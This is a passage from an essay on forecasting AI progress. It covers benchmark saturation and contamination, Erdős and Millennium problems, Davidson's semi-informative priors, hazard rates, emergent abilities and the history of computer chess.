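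The effort needed to make an unsaturated benchmark is more informative than the number of benchmarks produced. Greg Burnham said on the same podcast that it used to be "too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero", whereas makers now have to be cleverer and will sometimes be wrong about what is unsaturated. If finding a task that AI fails used to take an afternoon and now takes a team several months, that is evidence that such tasks are getting rarer, at least among those that are practical to test. Burnham does not expect them to run out soon. He pointed out that anyone who spends half a day trying to get AI to do something useful, and fails, has the start of a benchmark.

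### What the saturation studies measured

In the toy model's starting case, every unsolved benchmark is less than two years old. The real record looks similar. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (November 2025), Deveci and Ataman collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had officially reported for their models on 52 benchmarks. At least one company's models had reached 80% on 27 of them. Of the 25 on which none had, 15 dated from 2025 and 8 from 2024. The only two older ones, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, both test video understanding.

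These percentages don't quite support the paper's claim that models had surpassed nearly every benchmark from before 2025. Ten of the unsolved benchmarks came from before 2025. At least 15 of the 52 benchmarks came from 2025, so at most 37 were older, and at least 27% of those were still unsolved. The age pattern is still striking, and it is what we would expect if makers keep setting benchmarks just beyond what current models can do.

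It isn't proof that they do, because the companies also choose which results to report. Deveci and Ataman found that once a company's models score highly on a benchmark, the company tends to use it less or drop it. A benchmark that a company abandoned at 75% would therefore stay unsolved on the list, even if the company's current models could answer every question correctly.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* measures something else. Its sample is 60 text-only benchmarks, mostly ones that developers had used in at least five of the 61 reports and model descriptions that Akhtar and colleagues reviewed. For each benchmark they took the gap between the best score and the fifth best, and divided it by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. They turned the result, *R*, into an index:

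saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five are practically tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. The 29 benchmarks with high or very high saturation are those with an index of at least 0.7.

The index measures how close together the top scores are, whether they are high or low. The study's definition of saturation also requires scores near the ceiling, but the index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish a solved benchmark from one on which every system is stuck. On a 400-question benchmark, the index is about 0.79 if the best system scores 90% and the fifth-best 85%, but about 0.88 if they score 30% and 25%. The benchmark that AI mostly fails therefore counts as more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that high saturation can occur at low scores, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that the 29 of 60 benchmarks classed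 as saturated have been solved.

The number 29 also depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the study calculates uncertainty as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so the 400 questions count as 20. If all 400 counted, the index for the 90% and 85% scores would fall from 0.79 to about 0.01. When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual number of questions across their whole sample, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of the study's five.

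The study gives weak evidence that older benchmarks are more saturated. The average index was 0.51 for benchmarks under two years old, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for those over five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Selection may have flattened it. If developers stop using saturated benchmarks, the old ones that still appear in their reports are disproportionately unsaturated. But in a regression analysis, which considers several features at once, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, with larger benchmarks less saturated.

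### Are benchmark lifetimes getting shorter?

Neither study answers this, because each took a single snapshot. To find out, a researcher would have to follow benchmarks from release and compare, say, the share of each year's benchmarks that systems solved within 12 months.

A popular shortcut, plotting how long each solved benchmark lasted against its release date, exaggerates the decline in benchmark lifetimes. Any benchmark from January 2025 that AI had solved by December 2026 must have lasted less than two years, while one from 2015 could have lasted ten. The recent benchmarks that will last ten years are missing from the plot because nobody has solved them yet, so the plot would slope downwards even if lifetimes had never changed.

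The individual cases are mixed. El Filali and Bedar say that early benchmarks such as ImageNet, an image-recognition test, drove progress for years, and that the cycle now takes months. According to a paper that Esposito and Zhang cite, systems passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a 2019 language test, within eighteen months. GPQA, released in 2023, lasted about two years. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

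Benchmark lifetimes are probably shorter than in the ImageNet era, but it is much less clear whether they have kept shrinking since about 2023. A forecaster would also need to know how high the makers aimed. In the table above, lifetimes stay at two years when the rate of progress doubles and makers aim twice as high. Lifetimes can therefore hold steady while progress accelerates, and shorter lifetimes may only mean that makers have become less ambitious.

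### When the questions leak

Scores can also rise because models saw the questions or answers during training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the models examined could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. Models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, partly because some tests required things that the problem description left out. OpenAI concluded that gains on this version of SWE-bench increasingly reflected exposure during training, and stopped reporting scores on it.

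In the toy model, if ability rises by 5 points a year and leaks add another 5 to scores, a benchmark that should last two years lasts one. A forecaster who ignored the leaks would think progress was twice as fast as it is.

The jump in SWE-Bench Pro scores also needs careful interpretation. In a later audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, OpenAI's automated checks flagged 200 (27.4%) as broken, and a separate human review identified 249. If a sound solution always failed on a broken task, no system could honestly score above about 73%, yet the best score was 80.3%. Either many of the flagged tasks are still passable (a faulty test can be too lenient as well as too strict), or the models drew on information about what the tests required. Much of the rise from 23.3% may well be real, but the last few points are weak evidence of greater ability.

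A forecaster can often tell whether a model's score reflects leaked answers or ability, because a model that has memorised answers should do worse on new questions of the same kind, and worse on a private set than on the public one. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks and concluded that secrecy doesn't prevent saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show much either way. Shortcuts are harder to detect than leaks because they work on new questions too. According to shash42, at least half of MMMU Pro, a test of reasoning about images, can be answered without seeing the images.

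An unsolved problem has no known answer to leak, which is a strong reason to look at open problems. But the people who keep lists of them also choose which ones to include.

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. When someone solves a problem, Bloom stops listing it as open. AI has therefore solved none of the problems on the open list, and this would be true even if AI were solving one every hour.

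Problems can remain on such a list for reasons other than difficulty. Some are still open because few people have tried them, and others are listed as open although they have already been solved. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers he hadn't known about, and that "open" on his site means only that he is unaware of a solution.

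The first problems that AI solved by itself also tended to be easy. In late November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved Problem 124 as the site then stated it, which turned out to be easier than a version in an earlier paper. In January 2026 Tony Feng and colleagues reported running a system based on Google's Gemini on 700 problems that the site listed as open. They counted 13 as addressed. Eight of these already had solutions in the literature, and the system produced seemingly new solutions to the other five. They concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

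News reports of solved problems leave out the failures, so we need projects that count every attempt to estimate the success rate. One project tried 700 problems and found five apparently new solutions, or 0.7%. Another used AI on 353 Erdős problems that people had translated into a formal language so that software could check every proof. It solved nine, or 2.5%. These rates are far less impressive than a list of nine solved problems. But they describe particular systems with particular budgets, so they are a minimum for what AI could have done with more effort.

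The same nine successes also fit very different forecasts. Perhaps 35 of the 353 problems were neglected but fairly easy, and the system could solve a quarter of those and none of the rest. Solving all the remaining easy ones would then add only about 26 more, and progress would stop there until AI improved. Or perhaps the system had a 2.5% chance on every problem, whether hard or easy, in which case more attempts would keep producing results. The history of the solved problems can help distinguish these cases by showing whether good mathematicians had worked on them seriously and failed. For the early successes, the evidence mostly suggested that the problems had been neglected.

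A sceptic who said in early 2026 that AI was mostly clearing up forgotten problems had read the evidence correctly. By the autumn, that no longer described what AI could do. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems were not neglected, since many of the best mathematicians had worked on them. The earlier evidence showed only which problems get solved first. Those tend to be the easiest on any list, whether the solver is about to stall or about to solve the hardest ones.

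### Challenges that escape this criticism

A standing challenge is better evidence if people set it long ago, for reasons unrelated to what current AI systems get wrong. Alan Turing proposed his conversation test in 1950, when there were no chat programs whose weaknesses he could have targeted. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven problems in 2000 because they were important and mathematicians had long failed to solve them. AI's later failures on these challenges were therefore not built in by the selection, whereas the IKEA test and Humanity's Last Exam exist in their present form because AI failed them.

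The Millennium problems were filtered differently. The institute picked problems that people had failed to solve, so the list is a poor guide to whether AI has reached the human level. It is a much better guide to whether AI is improving, because nobody adds a new problem when an old one is settled. Six of the seven were open at the start of September 2026, and AI had settled two of them by the end of November. In the toy model, by contrast, the number of unsolved benchmarks could have stayed at 40 throughout.

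An old challenge loses this advantage if people pick it out afterwards. Someone who points in December 2026 to P versus NP, which is still open, as proof of what AI can't do has chosen it after seeing which problems were settled. So has someone who cites only the Riemann hypothesis as proof of what AI can do. Reporting the whole list, two settled and four not, corrects for this. Where there is no ready-made list, forecasters can write down today which challenges they will count, and keep counting them even if the results are inconvenient.

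## Estimate a waiting time from the record of failure

Suppose a challenge has passed the earlier checks: its rules are sensible, capable people have tried it, and it wasn't selected for being hard for AI. The forecaster still has to estimate how long it will remain unsolved, and may have little evidence except past failures. Those failures are somewhat informative, because a task people have failed at for sixty years is probably harder than one they have failed at for six. But to estimate a waiting time from them, the forecaster must assume how the chance of success changes over time, and the estimate often depends more on that assumption than on the record.

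### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a *trial*, meaning one unit of opportunity, and assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance *p* of success. Before seeing any evidence, he considered every value of *p* between 0 and 1 equally likely.

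The same assumptions work for a challenge on which every trial has failed. Imagine that a computer picks *p* at random between 0 and 1. For each trial it picks another random number, and the trial succeeds if that number is below *p*. After *n* trials there are *n* + 1 random numbers, counting *p* itself, and the trials have all failed only if *p* is the smallest. Each number is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of *n* straight failures is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of *n* + *m* straight failures is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *m* trials fail, given that *n* already have. Subtracting that from 1 gives Laplace's *rule of succession* and its extension to several trials:

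chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(*n* + 2)

chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials = *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies this rule to AGI. The paper counts a system as AGI only if it also costs no more than a human doing the same work. AI research is usually dated to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 the field had gone 64 years without producing AGI. The rule gives a chance of 1/66, or 1.5%, for the next year, and 16/81, or about 20%, for the 16 years to the end of 2036.

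### Why 20% is too high

Davidson calculated this figure in order to reject it. The rule starts from a 50% chance that the first trial succeeds, so someone who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. A forecast that starts with probabilities this high will still be too high after 64 failures.

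He also objected that the early forecasts depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. With two-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first ten years would have been 83%, and with one-month trials it would have been 99%. The choice matters less once the record is long. With one-month trials, the forecast for 2021 to 2036 is 192/961, which is still 20%.

His remedy keeps Laplace's set-up but lets the forecaster choose the starting point. Laplace's rule behaves as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the real trials began. Davidson replaces these with *v* imaginary successes and enough imaginary failures to make the chance of success on the first trial equal to *f*. After *n* real failures,

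chance that the next trial succeeds = 1/(1/*f* + *n*/*v*)

With *f* = 1/2 and *v* = 1, this is Laplace's rule again. A higher *v* makes the forecaster's estimate fall more slowly as failures accumulate. After 100 failures, an estimate that started at 1/100 will fall to 1/1100 if *v* is 0.1, to 1/200 if it is 1, and only to 1/110 if it is 10. Davidson found the first change much too large and the last much too small, and preferred values of *v* between 0.5 and 1.

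When *v* is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1). With *f* = 1/300, the forecast for AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%, instead of 20%.

| First-trial chance, *f* | Chance of success in any 16 years, before anyone has tried | Same, after 64 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
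| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

This table weakens the argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried for so long. The 64 failures greatly lower the forecast of someone who expected quick success. Someone who starts at 1/1000 ends up with a very low forecast, but almost entirely because they assumed from the outset that AGI would be extremely hard. Davidson concluded that the record of failure mainly rules out great confidence that AGI is near, and cannot by itself justify a very low forecast.

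The record is also evidence against Laplace's starting point. The chance of 64 straight failures was 1/65, or 1.5%, under his rule and 82% with *f* = 1/300. A forecaster who began with even odds between the two rules should now favour *f* = 1/300 by about 54 to 1.

### Where the 1/300 came from

Because so much depends on *f*, Davidson looked at four groups of things that resemble AGI in some respect and asked what first-year chance each would suggest.

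| Comparison group | What it suggests for *f* | How informative he thought it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or perhaps 1/300, since otherwise we should expect too many of them to arrive each decade | Weakly |
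| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130, assuming there have been two | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the first group he listed 11 successful efforts, which took a median of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out the fields that never succeeded, so he lowered his cautious estimate to a 25% chance within the first 100 years. That corresponds to *f* = 1/300.

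He called all four arguments fairly weak, preferred a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. This is a modest basis for a forecast, but it is better than a 50% chance that nobody believes. It also makes disagreements more specific, because somebody who thinks 4% is absurdly low has to say which comparison group he should have used instead.

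### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains Davidson's method with diagrams. It gives his best guess for *f* as 4%, but that is roughly his calendar-year forecast for 2036. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong objected that nobody can identify a clear-cut first trial at building AGI, so it makes no sense to give that trial a probability or to derive the chances of every later trial from it. The commenter called the method "useless".

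A forecaster can answer part of this objection by starting with an estimate for a long period, such as a 25% chance of success within a century, and working back to the *f* that produces it. This doesn't require any opinion about 1957. Someone who prefers monthly trials will get an *f* of about 1/3600 and the same 4% for 2036. Davidson points out that a forecaster can even do without trials and treat the formula as a curve that spreads probability over the total time AGI might take.

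The commenter is right that the trials are unrealistic, since AGI was surely more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. Davidson tested versions in which several separate abilities must all be in place, keeping the chance of success in the first century at 25%. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two abilities and to 6.9% with a hundred, because these versions have less probability in the early years and more in later ones. He thought other reasonable models would also change the forecast by no more than a factor of two.

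That reassurance is weaker than it sounds. He allowed one exception, a model in which the years from 2020 to 2036 are unusually promising or unpromising, but set it aside because a forecaster who knows nothing about how AI works would have no grounds for it. Many people who expected AGI soon thought that what the systems could do gave them such grounds, and his method deliberately excludes that evidence.

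### What counts as a trial

So far a trial has been a calendar year. This is convenient, but it means that every year without AGI counts as a failure, however much AI improved. If we count 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, the chance of AGI in the following 16 years falls from 4.22% to 4.16%. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 falls to 2.6%, because there are fewer years left. Both estimates fall even though chatbots reached more than a billion people and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis during those six years.

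People have not worked about equally hard on AI every year, so calendar years are a poor unit for counting trials. Suppose the total amount of work ever done doubles every five years. The next five years will then bring as much work as all the years so far. If each unit of work is a trial, the number of future trials, *m*, equals the number of past failures, *n*, and Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 50% for the next five years. If each calendar year is a trial instead, the chance after 64 years of failure is 5/70, or about 7%.

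Neither figure is a good forecast, but they differ only because of the choice of unit. For comparison, changing *v* from 1 to 0.5 in the calendar-year version with *f* = 1/300 lowers the forecast for 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

Counting raw units of work would also give every new five-year period a 50% chance of success if the doubling continued, even after a thousand years of failure. Davidson considered this unreasonable, so he counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years (years of work by one researcher) as one trial. Going from a thousand researcher-years to two thousand then counts for as much as going from a million to two million. The idea is that we don't know even roughly how much work AGI needs. When research grows at a steady percentage, each year has the same number of trials, and unusually fast growth produces more.

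Research effort in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, and Davidson took that as normal growth. For AI he used 11%, based on the number of published papers. A year of AI research then counts as about two and a half normal years, so the 64 failed years become roughly 159 and the 16 future ones roughly 40. With *f* = 1/300, the chance is 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%. The forecast only doubles because the adjustment multiplies past failures, as well as future chances, by two and a half.

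He also defined trials by the computation used to train the largest AI system. Between 1956 and 2020, the price of computation fell by a factor of about 100 billion, and spending on the largest system rose to an estimated $4.6 million. He considered two scenarios for the largest training run by 2036, one costing $100 million and the other $100 billion. Developers passed the lower figure within a few years. His central estimate using this definition was 15%.

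Part of that increase comes from a later starting date. He gave half the weight to models that start counting only when developers first used about as much computation as it would take to run a human brain for two weeks. Earlier failures are weak evidence if nobody had the necessary machines. For any old challenge, the count should likewise start when people first had tools that might have worked, which may be long after someone announced the challenge.

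Starting the count too early makes the forecast too low. If the count starts in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have tried to automate their work since then, it includes about 7,000 failed years. With *f* = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 0.2%. But progress in most of those years was very slow, so Davidson weighted each year by the growth in output per person. This reduced the years before 1956 to 139 trials and raised the forecast to 3.1%.

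For his overall estimate, he initially gave 30% weight each to the versions based on calendar years, researcher-years and computation, and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of the versions that had given the highest probability of AGI by 2020. This produced about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Other inputs he found plausible produced chances from 1% to 18%.

Mathematics now has the same problem with units. OpenAI ran 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a total of 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. An agent-hour could be worth much less or much more than an hour of a mathematician's time. But a forecaster who counted each calendar year as one trial would have recorded the effort as 1% of a trial.

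### Constant, falling and rising hazard rates

The *hazard rate* is the chance of success in the next unit of time, given no success so far. Forecasters can look at the same failures and disagree about whether the hazard rate is constant, falling or rising.

If the hazard rate is constant, past failures give no new information about the chance of success. A radioactive atom that has lasted a million years is as likely to decay tomorrow as a new one. For a research problem, a constant rate makes sense only if the forecaster already knows how hard the problem is, which corresponds to a very large *v* in Davidson's formula. Even then it eventually becomes implausible, because someone who gave a problem a 1 in 300 chance of being solved each year should surely revise that estimate after 10,000 years without success.

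Laplace's rule has a falling hazard rate. The true chance *p* stays the same, but each failure lowers our estimate of it. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached nearly the same formula in 1993 without mentioning trials. If we come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 50% chance that we are in the second half, in which case it has no more time left than it has already lasted. More generally, something that has lasted *n* years will end within the next *m* years with probability *m*/(*n* + *m*).

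Gott's favourite example was the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969, when it was eight years old. His method gave a 50% chance that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down after 20. The *Lindy effect* is a similar claim about things that don't wear out, such as books. The longer a book has been in print, the longer we should expect it to stay in print.

By this reasoning, a problem that has been open for 50 years would probably stay open for about another 50. Davidson distrusts the inference because it ignores everything else we know. For example, a building that has stood for a month will almost certainly stand for much longer than another month, since most buildings do. The inference works better when something has already lasted far longer than anyone expected, because its age is then stronger evidence than the original expectation.

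Gott's argument also works only if the moment of observation is random, and for AI challenges it usually isn't. Public interest in whether AI can do something tends to rise as systems get close to doing it. If the number of people asking doubles every few years until the challenge is solved, most of those who ever ask will do so near the end, when the method would predict too long a wait.

A rising hazard rate makes sense when each year brings better tools or more effort, or when we have good reason to expect success by some deadline. Suppose we are sure that a problem will be solved within 300 years and at first consider every year equally likely. Each failure eliminates one year, so the chance of success in the next one rises. Davidson used a similar model with computation in place of years. It ranged from the amount needed to run a brain for two weeks to roughly the amount evolution used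 to produce human intelligence, with a 20% chance that AGI would need even more. The model gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 if spending grew slowly and 29% if it grew fast, the highest results of any model he considered.

The table compares the chance of success in the next ten years under simple versions of each assumption.

| Years of failure so far | Constant: 1% every year | Falling: rule of succession | Rising: certain within 300 years |
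|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 48% | 3.4% |
| 60 | 9.6% | 14% | 4.2% |
| 200 | 9.6% | 4.7% | 10% |

A run of failures on one challenge is weak evidence about which column is right. It can count against a rule that made early success likely, as it did with Laplace's, but it can't show whether the next decade will be like the last one. A forecaster needs other evidence for that, such as how long similar challenges have lasted.

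### How long conjectures last

Mathematics has an unusually good record, because people usually write down when a conjecture was posed and when it was settled. The forecasting research project AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Bergal reports in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the share still open closely fits a constant hazard rate with a half-life of 117 years, meaning that about half are still open 117 years after they were posed, and about a quarter after 234.

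Many of the conjectures are still open, and leaving them out would distort the result, as it does with benchmark lifetimes. AI Impacts used the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, a standard method from medical statistics, where patients who are still alive when a study ends pose the same problem.

For each age at which a conjecture was settled, the method takes the conjectures known to have stayed open until that age and calculates the share that remained open past it. It then multiplies these shares together. Suppose mathematicians settled one of five conjectures after 20 years and another after 60, and the other three are still open at ages 40, 90 and 120.

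1. At age 20, all five are in the count and one falls, so 4/5 survive.
2. At age 40, one leaves the count because nobody knows what will happen to it later. The estimate stays at 4/5.
3. At age 60, three are in the count and one falls, so 2/3 of them survive. The estimate becomes 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%.

If we had looked only at the two settled conjectures, we would have concluded that none last beyond 60 years. The method also uses the open ones, each of which has lasted at least as long as its current age. It assumes that the conjectures that leave the count early are no harder or easier than those that stay, and it becomes unreliable at high ages, where few are left. In the AI Impacts data, the estimate reached zero at 750 years, and the fitted curve omits that point because the spreadsheet function could not handle a zero.

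The larger problem is which conjectures made it onto Wikipedia. Bergal lists several possible biases:

- People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. Forgotten open problems would then be missing, and the true half-life would be longer.
- Especially hard conjectures may become famous because they are hard. The half-life for ordinary ones would then be shorter.
- Very recently solved conjectures are probably easier to remember, which matters because the rate at which people pose conjectures has changed.
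- There are few data points for the latter hundred years, so the estimate could easily be off there.

The first two biases push in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either. The 117-year figure is best read as roughly a century, and it applies to conjectures that people remember.

### Two Millennium problems in one year

A half-life of 117 years means a hazard rate of 0.59% a year for each problem, which is the source of the 1/170 in Davidson's comparison groups. Laplace's rule happens to give about the same rate for the Riemann hypothesis. By the end of 2025 the problem had been open for 166 full years since 1859, so the rule gives 1/168, or 0.6%.

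The Millennium problems are a fair test of the figure, although we might expect them to last longer than average because people chose them for being hard. Between 2000 and the end of 2025, the seven problems were open for about 155 years in total, counting Poincaré's until Perelman finished posting his proof in 2003. At 0.59% a year, we would expect 0.9 solutions in that time, and there was one.

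At the start of 2026 six problems were open. If each had a 0.59% chance, independently of the others, the probabilities for the year were:

at least one solved = 1 − 0.9941⁶ = 3.5%

two or more solved = 1 − 0.9941⁶ − 6 × 0.0059 × 0.9941⁵ = 0.05%

The second figure is about 1 in 1,900. AI then settled two of the six within eleven weeks.

Something that improbable is a strong reason to doubt the assumptions, but the figure exaggerates the surprise. We are looking at 2026 because it was remarkable, and the chance that two problems would be solved in the same year at least once from 2001 to 2026 was a little over 1%. The problems also weren't independent, since one new tool can help with several. The two solutions may be closer to a single surprise than to two, because both may reflect the arrival of AI systems that could do this kind of work.

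Even so, a higher hazard rate explains the result much better. Suppose a forecaster gave a 5% chance in January 2026 that new tools had raised the hazard rate to 10% per problem. Exactly two solutions in the year would have a probability of 9.8% at that rate and 0.05% at the old one. The likelihood ratio is about 190, which raises the forecaster's probability from 5% to 91%. The 10% is only an example, but many other high rates would also fit the result much better than the old one.

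The old rate came from centuries of mathematics by people, and it described the first 25 years of the Millennium problems well. The mistake would be to assume that it still held once people were no longer the only ones doing the work. The record of failures could not have shown the change, because on 7 September 2026 it looked just as it should have under the old rate.

The new rate is much harder to estimate. If we treat the two solutions as random events in a single year, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about one solution every four years to seven a year. A forecaster also can't assume that the new rate applies to the four remaining problems, because the two already solved were probably the easiest for AI. These calculations cover only proofs of famous conjectures, so they can't be used to estimate the hazard rate for something like household robots, where the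 tools and obstacles are different.

### When to use a base rate and when to drop it

A rate taken from past cases is most useful when nobody can measure how close a solution is. In 2010 no one could have said what fraction of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis mathematicians already had. A forecast of 0.59% a year would have been sensible, and a forecaster would have needed a reason to say 5%. The rate also makes "not in my lifetime" a bolder forecast than it sounds. At 0.59% a year, a single problem has a 26% chance of being solved within 50 years, and there is a 30% chance that at least one of six will be solved within ten.

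Davidson recommends his method when we are deeply uncertain how hard a project is and know of no close parallels that took a predictable time. If we can see what share of the distance a field has covered and how fast it is moving, as with the number of transistors on a chip, extrapolation is better. If there would be obvious warning signs long before the event, as with a large settlement on Mars, the method may still help predict when those signs will appear. If there is a date by which success is very likely, a model with a rising hazard rate will do better.

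He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, following the formula alone would lower his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. AGI did not arrive by then. Someone whose only new evidence since 2020 was the passage of time and the growth in researchers and computation could defend 4.6% today. Anyone who has used current AI systems knows much more than that, so for them the number is at most a starting point.

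A change of tools is the clearest reason to drop an old rate, but it is hard to recognise at the time, and people have announced many revolutions in AI that came to little. A forecaster can give weight to both the old rate and a new one. Giving 95% weight to the 0.59% rate and 5% to the 10% rate would have put the chance of two or more Millennium solutions in 2026 at 0.6%. That is still low, but it is twelve times the chance under the old rate alone, and the forecaster would have been ready to change their mind quickly in the autumn.

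## Look for progress below the threshold

A base rate treats every failure alike. A chess program that loses in 15 moves and one that lasts 80 each add one loss to the record, although the second is probably much closer to winning. A forecaster who can measure how close the failures come to success, and how fast the gap is closing, can estimate a date from that trend instead of from the number of failures.

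### How steady progress can look like none

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a system must get all of them right. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the task succeeds with probability *p*²⁰. A system that is 90% reliable at each step finishes the task 12% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable finishes it 82% of the time.

Now let the error rate per step halve every year:

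| Year | Errors per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 10% | 12% |
| 4 | 5% | 36% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 60% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 78% |

Someone who gave the system 100 such tasks each year would almost certainly see no successes in the first year and about one in the second. By the fifth year, the system would pass most of them. People would call this a breakthrough, even though the system had improved at the same pace throughout.

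The zero in year 1 is very weak evidence about when the breakthrough will come. This system, which will pass half the tasks within four years, had a 99.6% chance of scoring zero, compared with 100% for a system that will never manage the task. The likelihood ratio is 0.996, so the zero should barely change the forecast.

A score of zero does set an upper limit. If a system fails all 100 tasks, its true success rate is probably below about 3%, so its reliability per step is probably below 84%, but that reliability could be anywhere under the limit. Even a forecaster who knew that errors halve every year could only say that the system will pass half the tasks in two to five years.

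In real tasks, errors cluster, and a system that checks its work can repair some of them, so the exact curve will differ. We should still expect a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb whenever a score depends on many things going right together.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 and 2023, AI researchers argued about whether language models improve in jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and they collected dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic questions, scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed near zero in versions with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), then rose sharply at that size. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating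 from smaller models.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came from the scoring. An arithmetic answer got full marks if every digit was right and nothing otherwise, so it worked like a smaller version of the 20-step task. When they counted how many characters were wrong instead, the same models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, they found that small models scored a little above zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model's top choice was correct.

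Wei answered that people often care about these strict measures, since a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. That is a fair point about what matters to users, but it doesn't show that the jump was unpredictable.

Later work partly supported each side. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. The forecast averaged the logarithm of the success rate, which still shows differences below 1%, where an ordinary score looks flat. On the other hand, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found benchmarks on which models stayed at chance level until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, and the threshold remained under smoother scoring. Schaeffer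 and a different group of colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one.

So a finer measure will often show gradual progress where a coarser one shows a jump, but not always. Someone also has to find that measure before the jump, which is much harder than finding it afterwards.

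### Computer chess

Chess had such a measure decades before any machine threatened the world champion.

The most famous early forecast did not use ratings, because no chess program was yet strong enough to have one. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the text of a talk from November 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it. Computers took thirty years longer than that to beat the world champion.

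In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish international master, bet the AI pioneer John McCarthy £500 that no chess program would beat him in a match within ten years. Other researchers later joined McCarthy's side. In a passage usually dated to 1973, Levy wrote that he would still win if the bet were extended by ten years. He doubted that a program would become an international master before 2000, and thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. He won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, the best program at the time, but said afterwards that the program was far stronger than he had thought possible when he made the bet.

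Two years later the computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up a prize for computer chess in three tiers. The Chess Programming Wiki gives the winners:

- $5,000 for the first machine to reach master status, which went to Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories for Belle. The wiki dates the machine to 1981, but most histories say it earned the master title in 1983.
- $10,000 for the first to reach international master status, which went in 1989 to five Carnegie Mellon graduate students for Deep Thought.
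- $100,000 for the first to beat a world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, and that July its creators Feng Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane split the money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize*.

Someone who watched only the top tier would have seen no progress for 17 years. The two lower tiers showed that machines were improving, and the ratings showed it in more detail.

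A chess rating works like the scale of ability and difficulty, with the opponent as the difficulty. A player who is *d* points weaker than the opponent can expect this share of the points:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400))

The table compares the leading programs' approximate American ratings with 2,800, roughly the highest rating any person had reached by 1990.

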